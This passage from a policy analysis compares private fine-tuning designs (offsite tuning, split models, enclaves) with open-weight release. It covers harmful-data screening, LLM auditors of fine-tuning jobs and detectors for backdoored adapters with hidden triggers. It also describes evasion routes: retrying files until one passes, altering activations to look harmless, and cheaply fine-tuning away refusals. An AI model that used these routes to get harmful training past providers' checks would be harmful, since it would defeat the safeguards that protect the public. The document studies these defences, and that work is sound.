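These checks also stop some honest users. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Microsoft had rejected an organisation's file for violent content, which the organisation said it needed to build a classifier. It already had permission to change the content filters on its finished models, but this didn't cover the training check. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user complained that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe although OpenAI's own public moderation tool flagged none of the entries. These are individual complaints about files that outsiders can't check, and they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

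A hospital could easily run into the same problem, because its discharge letters mention overdoses, assaults and self-harm, and a filter that flags those subjects might reject a harmless file.

Even a small rate of mistakes matters when harmful jobs are rare. Here is an invented example. A provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful. Its screen catches 95% of harmful jobs and wrongly stops 2% of honest ones:

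- harmful jobs stopped: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- honest jobs stopped: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

So the provider stops about 200 honest users to catch 9 or 10 harmful ones, which means only about one in 22 stopped jobs is harmful.

The provider can manage the stopped jobs if it can look at the files. At half an hour each, its staff could review all 209 or so in about 105 hours and let the honest ones through. With a design that keeps the files private, the staff may have nothing to review. The provider would then have to reject the 200 honest users, ask them to reveal their data, or let some of the harmful jobs through.

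Repeated attempts make it more likely that a harmful job will be accepted. If a malicious user had an independent 5% chance of success each time, 14 attempts would give them a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The provider could ban anyone who has a job refused, but in this example that would ban 20 honest users for every malicious one.

### The conflict in split fine-tuning

In an undefended split, the provider could rebuild the hospital's text and screen it as a hosted service would, but the hospital would have gained little privacy from splitting the model. A defence that works prevents the provider from reading the records, whether to learn about patients or to look for bomb-making instructions. The better a defence scores on privacy in the tests by Shi and colleagues, the less the provider can see of the data.

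A provider might be able to check for harm without reconstructing the user's text. Tian and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations, rather than the text, of 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. Late in the model, it was more than 97% likely to score a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A provider that runs the middle layers could train a similar classifier on public examples and apply it to whatever the user sends.

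Tian and colleagues didn't test this use, and it has two obvious weaknesses. A defence that scrambles activations to hide the text might also hide whether the text is harmful. The user also controls the first layers, which produce the activations the provider would check, so a malicious user could alter those activations to look harmless.

### Screening code inside an enclave

An enclave offers a better way out of this conflict, because code can read the records there without any person doing so. The hospital and the provider would agree on a screening program in the same way that they agree on the training program:

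1. The screening program becomes part of the code that both sides approve, so its hash appears in the attestation.
2. The enclave decrypts the records and runs the screen on them before any training.
3. If the records pass, training starts. If they fail, the enclave deletes them and stops.
4. The provider learns only whether the job passed. The hospital can receive more detail, such as which letters caused the failure.

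Microsoft already does something similar without the hardware guarantee. It says it runs its checks in a private workspace for each customer, doesn't store training data for the checks, and keeps only the verdict. Customers have to trust Microsoft on this, whereas attestation would let the hospital check the screening program for itself.

The hospital would want to know that the screen doesn't leak information. A pass or fail is only one bit, but a provider could misuse even that by supplying a screen that fails whenever the records mention a particular person. A report on 13 categories could reveal up to 13 such facts. One protection would be to use the same screen for every customer and publish its hash, so that the provider couldn't tailor it to one hospital's records.

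The provider, by contrast, worries that a malicious user who can study the screening program can keep changing a file on their own computer until it passes. The two sides could publish the program but keep its classifier's weights encrypted, as they do with the main model. An independent auditor could then test the classifier for both of them.

False alarms would remain a problem, because the provider's staff couldn't look at a rejected file to see what went wrong. The hospital could remove the letters the screen flagged, or show only those to a reviewer. But those may be the most sensitive, such as letters about suicide attempts.

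The enclave experiments described earlier didn't include screening, and the screening results in this section come from services and experiments outside enclaves. The same screening code should produce the same results inside an enclave, including the same errors.

### Safeguards that don't need to read the data

A provider that controls the training can protect the model without inspecting the user's examples. Tian and colleagues' method, SafeHold, adds the provider's own safety training to every job. The provider prepares eight safety examples in advance and keeps an untouched copy of the original model for comparison. At each step, training has three goals:

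- to fit the user's examples
- to keep the probabilities for the first token of an answer to the safety examples close to the original model's
- to make every later token of a complete refusal likely

The third goal is necessary because a model can begin to refuse and then comply anyway. Tian and colleagues examined a model after harmful training and grouped 110 requests by how likely the model was to open with a refusal. Where that probability was 90% to 100%, the model still produced harmful content for 22 of 32 requests.

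SafeHold reduced the rate of harmful answers by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended training. Five other defences reduced it by 24 to 71 points less, so the weakest had almost no effect. Models trained with SafeHold also wrote correct code about 10 points more often than undefended ones, and wrongly refused only 2.7% of harmless requests in a test designed to provoke such mistakes.

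A hosted service could use SafeHold directly. An enclave could use it too, because the safety examples belong to the provider and the method doesn't require anyone to read the hospital's letters. If both sides approve a training program that includes SafeHold, the hospital can't switch it off.

Adding safety examples to the training data wouldn't work in ordinary offsite tuning, where the user runs the training. The provider could send the examples along with the emulator, but it couldn't make a malicious user include them. In a U-shaped split, the user computes the loss and trains the outer layers, and so controls what the model learns there. If the provider's middle layers stay frozen, about all the provider can do during training is stop responding.

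Some defences try to make the model resistant to harmful fine-tuning before the user receives anything. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) assumes that the provider must do this without access to the user's data or knowledge of how much of it is harmful, which fits the private designs well. But *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing defences fail when the fine-tuning is persistent, and in offsite tuning a user can train for as long as they like.

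The provider can also try to repair the model afterwards. The method in *SLDR* (2026) uses the provider's access to the weights and its own set of harmful prompts with safe answers. It scales the weights of one layer at a time to find the layers that most affect refusals, then restores safety in selected layers. In offsite tuning, the provider could try this after putting the returned adapter into the full model. The repair wouldn't change the hospital's own copy of the adapter and emulator.

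### Testing the tuned model

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, hate, self-harm and sensitive data. It blocks deployment if the failed answers in any category exceed that category's threshold. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks it if it produces harmful content too often.

These tests can also go wrong. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a model had failed even though it was trained with the same data and settings as one that had previously passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again.

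An offsite provider has the full model and the returned adapter, so it can run the same tests on the plug-in model. But it can't use the training data to decide what to test for. Egler and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much this matters.

Egler and colleagues built an auditor from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to investigate fine-tuning jobs. It could read the training file, question the model before and after tuning, and run a standard set of 330 harmful requests. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful jobs that had passed OpenAI's checks and five harmless ones, auditing each job 20 times. The table shows how often the auditor flagged the harmful jobs when it wrongly flagged the harmless ones in no more than 1% of audits.

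| What the auditor could do | Harmful jobs caught |
|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% |
| Run the standard test | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| Read the data, question the models and adapt the test to the data | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summarise the whole file and run code | 56.2% |

An offsite provider would be limited to the first two rows. The best result depended on reading the data, because the auditor used it to decide which questions to ask. A provider could run such an auditor in an enclave without seeing the records, but the auditor's own model would have to run there too, or the records would leave the enclave to reach it.

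The exact percentages are uncertain because only 100 audits were of honest jobs, so a 1% false alarm rate means one audit. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the auditor with every tool caught only 6.2% of the harmful jobs. Removing only its ability to run code reduced the 56.2% to 4.2%, a drop probably due more to the small sample than to the value of running code. A different arrangement, in which a second auditor reviewed ten separate audits, caught 49.4% with no false alarms, using only the training data and questions to the models.

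In the invented example, an auditor with a 56.2% detection rate and 1% false alarms would catch five or six of the 10 harmful jobs and stop about 100 honest ones. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still often evade the auditor. They also found that some alarms about honest jobs were partly justified. For example, a model tuned on a language with little training data sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful.

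Testing is harder in split fine-tuning because the provider can't run the complete model unless the hospital sends the layers it trained. In Jin and colleagues' PrivPair design, the hospital regularly sends its updated layers, so the provider could test the model even though the activations are scrambled. In Shi and colleagues' offline version of offsite tuning, the hospital keeps the trained adapters, so the provider can't test them.

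### Adapters with hidden triggers

The hardest adapters to test are those with a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger word or phrase appears. The user who trained the adapter knows the trigger but the provider doesn't, so an ordinary safety test will probably never include it. Researchers have tried to find backdoors by examining the adapter's weights, by testing its behaviour, and by having several parties test it together.

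Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, assembled 13,300 adapters, some clean and some with backdoors, and trained a classifier to tell them apart by their weights. The classifier doesn't need the training data or the trigger, and it doesn't have to run the language model. Its average accuracy was between 98% and 100% in the main tests, which covered several kinds of adapter and models with up to 13 billion weights. It also recognised some types of backdoor that it hadn't seen in training.

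This would suit offsite tuning well, since the provider receives the adapter and knows what it looked like before tuning. But the provider would first have to train many clean and backdoored adapters for its own model. In most of the tests, the classifier was trained and tested on adapters made by the same process, whereas a real attacker could use a different one. Sun and colleagues did, however, try five ways of altering an adapter to fool the classifier, and report that it still worked well. They tested LoRA and similar methods, so a provider that receives whole retrained layers would need to repeat the work.

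Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that simple measurements of the weights don't carry over between models. One statistic separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but on a 7-billion-weight model from the same family it scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The right threshold also changed with the adapter's rank, so one set at rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. Sun and colleagues' trained classifier did much better on models of around 7 billion weights, perhaps because it used all the adapter's weights and learned from many labelled examples.

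Lelle had more success testing the adapters' behaviour. The adapters taught a model to spot malicious instructions, and the backdoor made it approve them when the trigger appeared. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at around 95%, so a normal test showed nothing unusual. The detector put about 40 phrases in front of the inputs and measured how often each led to a wrong approval. It flagged an adapter if the average rate was high or if one phrase's rate stood out from the rest.

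When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, the detector identified every adapter correctly. When none did, it still caught 83% to 87% of the backdoors without flagging a clean adapter, because the backdoor had spread to a few other phrases. With a second, quite different trigger, the backdoor no longer spread this way. The measure of how far one phrase stood out was 0.029 for the clean adapter and 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 for the three backdoored ones, so it couldn't separate them. The average rate flagged two of the three backdoored adapters, and the third was right on the threshold.

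The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence, since the main experiment had only four clean adapters. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean adapters would still flag none of the four about 41% of the time. With thousands of honest customers, the provider would need to know the false-alarm rate much more precisely.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., September 2026) tested a method for groups that train together without a central provider. Sixteen participants each kept their own data and exchanged adapters with their neighbours. One of them had planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger word. Without a defence, the backdoor spread to participants who had never trained on a poisoned example. The models of the attacker's neighbours refused 48% to 63% of triggered requests on average.

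The CHORUS defence uses two tests. In one, each recipient gives the adapter a few example answers, including a refusal linked to an unusual word, and counts how often it copies the refusal. Backdoored adapters copied it much more often, even when the word wasn't the attacker's trigger. The recipients then vote on whether to reject the adapter.

The other test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The recipient collects sentences that might be the planted refusal and measures how much more likely each becomes once it appears as an example in the prompt. It compares the received adapter with its own:

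r = (increase for the received adapter) / (increase for the recipient's own adapter)

If the received adapter has memorised the sentence, it already gives it a high probability, so the example hardly changes that probability. An increase of 0.1 compared with 2.0 gives r = 0.05, which is suspicious. A value near 1 means the sentence is equally new to both.

Each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the backdoored adapters, but together the tests caught them all. CHORUS wrongly rejected between 0.1% and 4.7% of clean adapters, depending on the model and dataset, and made each run three to four times longer.

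An offsite provider couldn't rely on these results directly. Biswas and colleagues studied only backdoors that cause refusals, while the provider is more worried about a trigger that makes the model help with something dangerous. CHORUS also needs most recipients to be honest and share their findings, but in ordinary offsite tuning the provider is the only recipient. The method might fit better where several hospitals train one adapter together, as in FedOT. There, the provider has another reason to reject a bad adapter, because one hospital's backdoor could end up in the model they all use.

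### Serving the finished model

A backdoor that passes every test does nothing until somebody uses the trigger. If the provider serves the model, it can still catch the harmful answer at that point. It can filter each request and reply, suspend an account, or remove the adapter.

Offsite tuning leaves the provider some control. It never sees the training data, but it can refuse to plug in the adapter, or withdraw the plug-in model later if the hospital misuses it. However, both powers depend on the provider receiving every new patient's notes.

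If the provider instead lets the hospital run the plug-in model on its own computers, the notes stay private, but the provider loses control because the hospital then holds all the weights. Shi and colleagues' offline design leaves the provider some control, because the provider still runs the middle layers and can cut the hospital off. But the provider would have to decide whether to do so without reading the notes or the letters, perhaps based only on a complaint from outside.

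With an enclave, the provider can require approved code for both training and serving. That code could filter harmful answers without showing the letters to anyone at the provider. The provider could also refuse to release the key the next time the enclave starts, but an offline hospital machine that already has the key could keep running until it restarts. To prevent this, the approved code could shut down unless the provider renewed its permission every day or week. The hospital would then have to keep the machine connected, and its discharge letters would depend on the provider's continued approval.

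## Do these designs meet the reasons people want open weights?

A provider that can withdraw a model from people who misuse it can also withdraw it from a hospital. Once a hospital has downloaded a model with open weights, nobody can take it away. Some people want open weights for this reason, while others just want a cheap model they can adapt to their own work. Offsite tuning, split fine-tuning and enclaves suit the second group better.

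### What users say and do

In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration named three main benefits of open-weight models: they let more people take part in AI research and development, weaken a few companies' control of the market, and allow people to use AI without sharing their data with another company. The agency advised the government to monitor the risks and not to restrict open weights for the time being.

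Use of open-weight models has grown quickly since then. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, cites figures from Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many models. Open-weight models handled 7% of the tokens in this traffic in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. Token counts favour cheap models, because people use them for bulk work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimates that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue.

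Big companies seem more cautious than Vercel's customers. An executive at the consultancy PwC said in August that clients often asked about open weights but weren't yet using them at scale (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). Some companies may not know which of their models are open-weight; 27% of enterprises in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) couldn't say with confidence.

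The most common reason for wanting open weights is cost. Developers in Mozilla's 2026 survey ranked cost and privacy highest when choosing a model, and buyers also prioritized licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%). In McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, a survey from early 2025, 60% of decision-makers reported lower implementation costs with open tools. A software executive interviewed by Kulp also cited faster responses and worried that an AI company might build a competing product.

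The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reached similar conclusions when they investigated why American companies use Chinese models. Their report, which the committees' Republican chairmen released in November, lists cost, customisation and performance close to that of the leading models as reasons. The chairmen want companies to stop using these models, so they had no motive to exaggerate how useful companies find them.

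The investigation also shows how companies use the weights. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cites a count of more than 151,000 models that developers have derived from Qwen.

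Surveys of companies reveal less about people who want open weights for research or to avoid a provider's rules. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for open software, adds two more reasons for wanting them, which are being able to audit a model and to control how it is used.

The table compares the closed designs with these reasons. No leading provider appears to sell the two enclave versions for fine-tuning yet.

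| What users want | Hosted | Offsite | Split | Enclave in a cloud | Enclave on the user's premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better fit to a task | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private training data | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Private data during use | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Lower cost | At low volume | At low volume | No | At low volume | No |
| Control over versions and shutdown dates | No | No | No | No | Until the provider's permission expires |
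| Offline use | No | For training only | No | No | Until the provider's permission expires |
| Independence from a supplier | No | No | No | No | No |
| Research on the model's internals | No | On part of the model | On part of the model | With approved programs | With approved programs |
| Freedom from the provider's rules | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

### Fit to a task

All the designs let a hospital teach a model its house style, though offsite tuning may lose much of the benefit. But customisation can also mean choosing a much smaller model, as Airbnb did in one project.

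In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe a model that checks content for violations of Airbnb's rules on pricing and payment. It must answer within 200 milliseconds because Airbnb waits for the result before publishing the content. They fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on hundreds of thousands of examples and compared it with leading closed models on 10,000 other examples.

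They measured quality with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that really are violations) with recall R (the share of violations that the model flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, which gives an F1 of about 0.88. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's score from 0.563 to 0.902. The comparison slightly favours the tuned model, because Gibson and Elmalaha chose the threshold that gave it the best score on the test examples. A longer prompt raised the closed models' scores by one to three points, making them roughly level with the tuned Gemma. But GPT-6.1 Sol typically took about 900 milliseconds to answer, compared with 35 for the tuned Gemma.

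Airbnb also wanted to decide how cautious the model should be. With the weights, it can read the probability of a violation and set its own threshold. Most of the closed models returned only true or false.

A closed provider could match this by letting customers tune a small model and returning its probabilities. Google already lets customers tune its Flash-Lite models. An enclave could run such a model close to the user, whereas a split model would add a network delay to every answer. So none of this strictly requires open weights, but with them Airbnb didn't have to wait for a provider to offer it.

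### Private data

An enclave can protect both old records and new patients' notes, as long as the hardware is secure and someone has checked the code. Offsite tuning protects only the old records, and split fine-tuning depends on defences that later attacks may break.

Open weights protect data only if the user runs the model on its own computers or on a machine it trusts. Constellation Research notes that companies increasingly use open-weight models through managed services, where somebody else runs the machines. The host may then see the data, as a closed provider would, but the customer can choose the host. Airbnb's servers are in the United States, and the House committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

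An enclave running a closed model could therefore offer better privacy to a hospital that can't share its records with anyone than an ordinary hosted service running an open model. It would also address the software executive's worry about competition, at least for his data, because the AI company couldn't read it.

### Lower cost

A company that rents a GPU pays the same whether the GPU is busy or idle, while a hosted service charges for each request. Gibson and Elmalaha found that leading closed models were cheaper below about 15 to 30 requests per minute. Airbnb sends thousands per minute, and at that volume the closed models cost about a hundred times as much as its own GPU.

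A hospital that discharges 200 patients a day needs one letter about every seven minutes, roughly a hundredth of the lower end of that range. Letters are much longer than a one-word verdict, so their break-even point would be different, but a hospital this size might well save nothing by running its own model.

The closed designs can't offer the low prices that Airbnb got at high volume. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so hosts have to compete on price, but only the provider sets the price of a closed model. Split fine-tuning adds the cost of network traffic. An enclave in a cloud might add little if many customers share the machine, but a hospital with its own enclave has to pay for the hardware as well as the model.

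Open weights have drawbacks too. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a survey run with Mozilla, in which 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them running in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. Users of open models commonly had difficulty with deployment, maintenance and managing the machines, while few complained about the quality of the models. A hosted service takes care of that work, and a hospital might prefer to pay for one.

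### Versions and shutdown dates

Once the hospital has tested a model that writes its letters well, it may not want the model to change. With open weights, it can keep using the same model as long as it has a machine that can run it. If it uses a hosted service, the provider decides when to retire the base model, as OpenAI's customers have found.

The same is true of offsite and split tuning. The hospital may hold its trained layers and even the emulator, but the full model can't run without the provider's middle layers. The provider could promise in a contract to keep a version running for ten years. That would be enough for many customers, but it depends on the provider staying in business and remaining free to keep its promise.

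A provider can suddenly lose that freedom. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models weren't affected. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments, and that access began returning on July 1.

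If the hospital had been using a tuned version of one of these models on the provider's machines, it would have lost access to that version for 19 days. It could have switched to another Claude model, but it would have been without the tuning until it could train again. A downloaded model would have kept working. The government could still have banned its use, but would have had to enforce the ban against each user instead of sending one letter to one company.

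### An enclave at the hospital

A closed model comes closest to open weights when it runs in an enclave on the hospital's premises. All the weights are in the building, though encrypted, and the notes never have to leave it. Once the machine has received its keys, it can keep writing letters if the internet connection fails.

Since 2025, Google has offered Gemini for air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. So a provider can allow offline use of a closed model if it trusts the customer enough.

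How long the hospital can work offline depends on how often the machine needs the provider's permission. If each permission lasted seven days, an order like the one in June would have stopped the letters within a week. With 30-day permissions that the machine renewed daily, the hospital would have got through the 19 days without noticing.

But the longer permission that protects an honest hospital from a sudden cut-off also delays the provider's response to misuse by just as long. If the provider discovered on the first day that a customer was using the model to write malicious code, the customer could disconnect the machine and carry on for up to 30 days. A provider might give long permissions to hospitals and short ones to customers it knows less well.

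Escrow could partly protect against a permanent shutdown. Software buyers sometimes require the seller to leave a copy of the source code with a third party, which releases it if the seller goes bankrupt. A model provider could similarly leave the decryption key with a trustee. If the provider retired the model, the trustee would release the key to the hospital's enclave. The enclave would continue to run the approved code, so the hospital could keep using the model while the weights stayed secret.

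The hospital would still have some problems. A government order could bind the trustee as well as the provider, and moving the key to a trustee abroad might break export controls. The hospital would also depend on the chipmakers. If Intel or NVIDIA revoked a certificate because of a security flaw, the machine could fail its checks at the next restart. If the hardware wore out, the replacement would have to meet the conditions the provider had written years before.

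The provider would also lose the assurance that it could stop a harmful use, because the trustee could release the key against the provider's wishes. The trustee could refuse to help a customer who had broken the contract, but it would then have to judge what the customer was doing inside an enclave that nobody outside can read.

The hospital can gain full control only by breaking into the enclave. Attacks such as TEE.fail show that this is possible with physical access, so a provider has to consider whether it would trust the customer with the weights themselves.

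### Independence from suppliers

A country or company may want to avoid relying on a few foreign suppliers. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of AI through online services. Its author, who works for the AI company Reflection, argues for investment in open-weight models. Mozilla reports that 47 countries now restrict foreign processing for critical work.

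Enclaves can meet rules about where processing takes place. A hospital in Canada could run an American model in its own building without patient records crossing the border. But the hospital would still need permission from an American company, which could switch the model off and would have to obey the American government.

The House committees argue that open weights can also create dependence. Some Chinese developers' newer licences require certain big business customers to agree individual terms, and the committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreigners' use of its best models. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, though it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

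These facts mostly concern future versions. As IANS points out, a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for newer ones. But competitors will keep improving, so a company that can't get the next version may eventually have to switch to another model. Open weights make switching less urgent, and in the meantime the company can train the old model further itself.

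The committees also worry about behaviour that a developer has trained into a model, which remains after the model is downloaded. A user is more likely to find and remove it with the weights, though backdoors are hard to find even with full access. Some users don't know which model they are using. For example, Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

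### Freedom from the provider's rules

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. According to the House report covered in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu refused about 95% of harmful requests, but only 3% to 6% after further training that cost an estimated $4,400.

Many people who want fewer restrictions have harmless reasons. A hospital needs a model that will write about overdoses, and a company that moderates violent posts has to train a model on them. With a closed model, they may have to ask for an exception, which the provider can refuse without giving a reason.

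The closed designs give users more freedom only where the provider can't see what they are doing, such as during training in offsite tuning or throughout a well-defended split. The hospital and someone writing malicious code both get this freedom, so a provider that wants to prevent misuse has a strong reason to remove it.

*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, suggests that a developer could let a trusted, neutral third party decide which uses to allow. An enclave could then enforce published rules that the provider can't change for one customer. The hospital would know in advance that the model would write about overdoses. But the hospital would still have to follow someone else's rules, which some supporters of open weights object to.

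### Can controlled access replace release?

The general argument for keeping the weights and offering controlled use is older than most of these designs. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people interact with a model at arm's length instead of distributing it. Developers would have to limit harmful uses and stop users from getting round the limits by changing or copying the model, so that people could have the safe abilities without the dangerous ones.

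Shevlane thought this works best through the cloud and less well with software on the user's own hardware. Offsite tuning doesn't fit the proposal well, because an emulator is a working model that the user can change freely. Split fine-tuning fits better, because the user never holds the middle layers. An enclave at the hospital is software on the user's hardware, but it could still meet Shevlane's conditions if the hardware withstands attack.

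Researchers are the hardest users to satisfy because their needs depend on what they study. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers to learn what access they need. They divided access into five kinds: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background information such as its training data.

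Most tests of what models can do needed only the models' answers, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its answers, often had to inspect and change the weights and activations. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they had dropped some projects because they couldn't get enough access to suitable models.

Their solution was a "research API", an online service with more functions than ordinary customers get, at least for trusted researchers on relevant projects. Closed providers' commercial services in late 2026 show mixed progress on the main functions they asked for:

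- **Information about the model.** OpenAI confirmed the widths of two GPT-3.5 models only after Carlini and colleagues had worked them out from the outputs.
- **Logits.** OpenAI and Google restricted the features that made that attack possible, and most of the closed models in Airbnb's test returned no probabilities.
- **Stable versions.** OpenAI still retires base models, along with the tuned versions built on them.
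- **Fine-tuning.** Google and Amazon offer it on some models, but OpenAI is closing its service.
- **Related models to compare.** Amazon's Nova Forge provides unfinished versions of Nova from several stages of training, which is more than many open-weight releases include.

Researchers can sometimes get more access through private arrangements. Anthropic said in its June statement that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and that the testing took thousands of hours in total. This shows that outsiders can do serious work without a public release, although the company chose who took part.

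*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only query a model may miss problems that someone with its weights, activations and gradients would find. With gradients, for example, the auditor can calculate which change to a prompt is most likely to break a safeguard. Deeper access also lets auditors study the model's internals and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities.

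This is an argument for giving auditors access to the weights, which a provider can do without publishing them. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors work with a model's internals with little risk of a leak. Their position is closer to Bucknall and Trager's than it first appears, since both groups want some outsiders to have much deeper access than customers do.

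An enclave could provide it by running a researcher's program on the full model and releasing only the results. For example, a program that finds the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones might need to run thousands of prompts, but it would return only a list of perhaps 12,000 numbers. At two bytes each, that is 24 kilobytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a model the size of GPT-3.

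Exploratory research would fit these designs less easily. An interpretability researcher may look at thousands of activations before knowing what to measure, and change the program many times in an afternoon. If the provider has to approve each change, the work could become too slow to be practical. The provider could approve a general tool instead, but a tool flexible enough for this research might also be able to copy the weights out a little at a time.

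One advantage of controlled access over open weights is that it can let researchers study behaviour that appears only in the strongest models, which are closed. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns of a growing gap between the models that a lab's employees can use and those that outside safety researchers and auditors can use. A well-run access programme could close this gap, but publishing the weights of older models wouldn't. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, has examined how to give outside evaluators secure access to closed models.

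Who decides which researchers to admit may matter more than the technology. A provider might reject a critic, or withdraw access after an embarrassing result. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) therefore recommended an independent body to run researcher access, with legal protection for people who report problems responsibly. Researchers don't need permission to study a model with open weights. Other researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a result from a closed model can become impossible to check once the provider retires the model.
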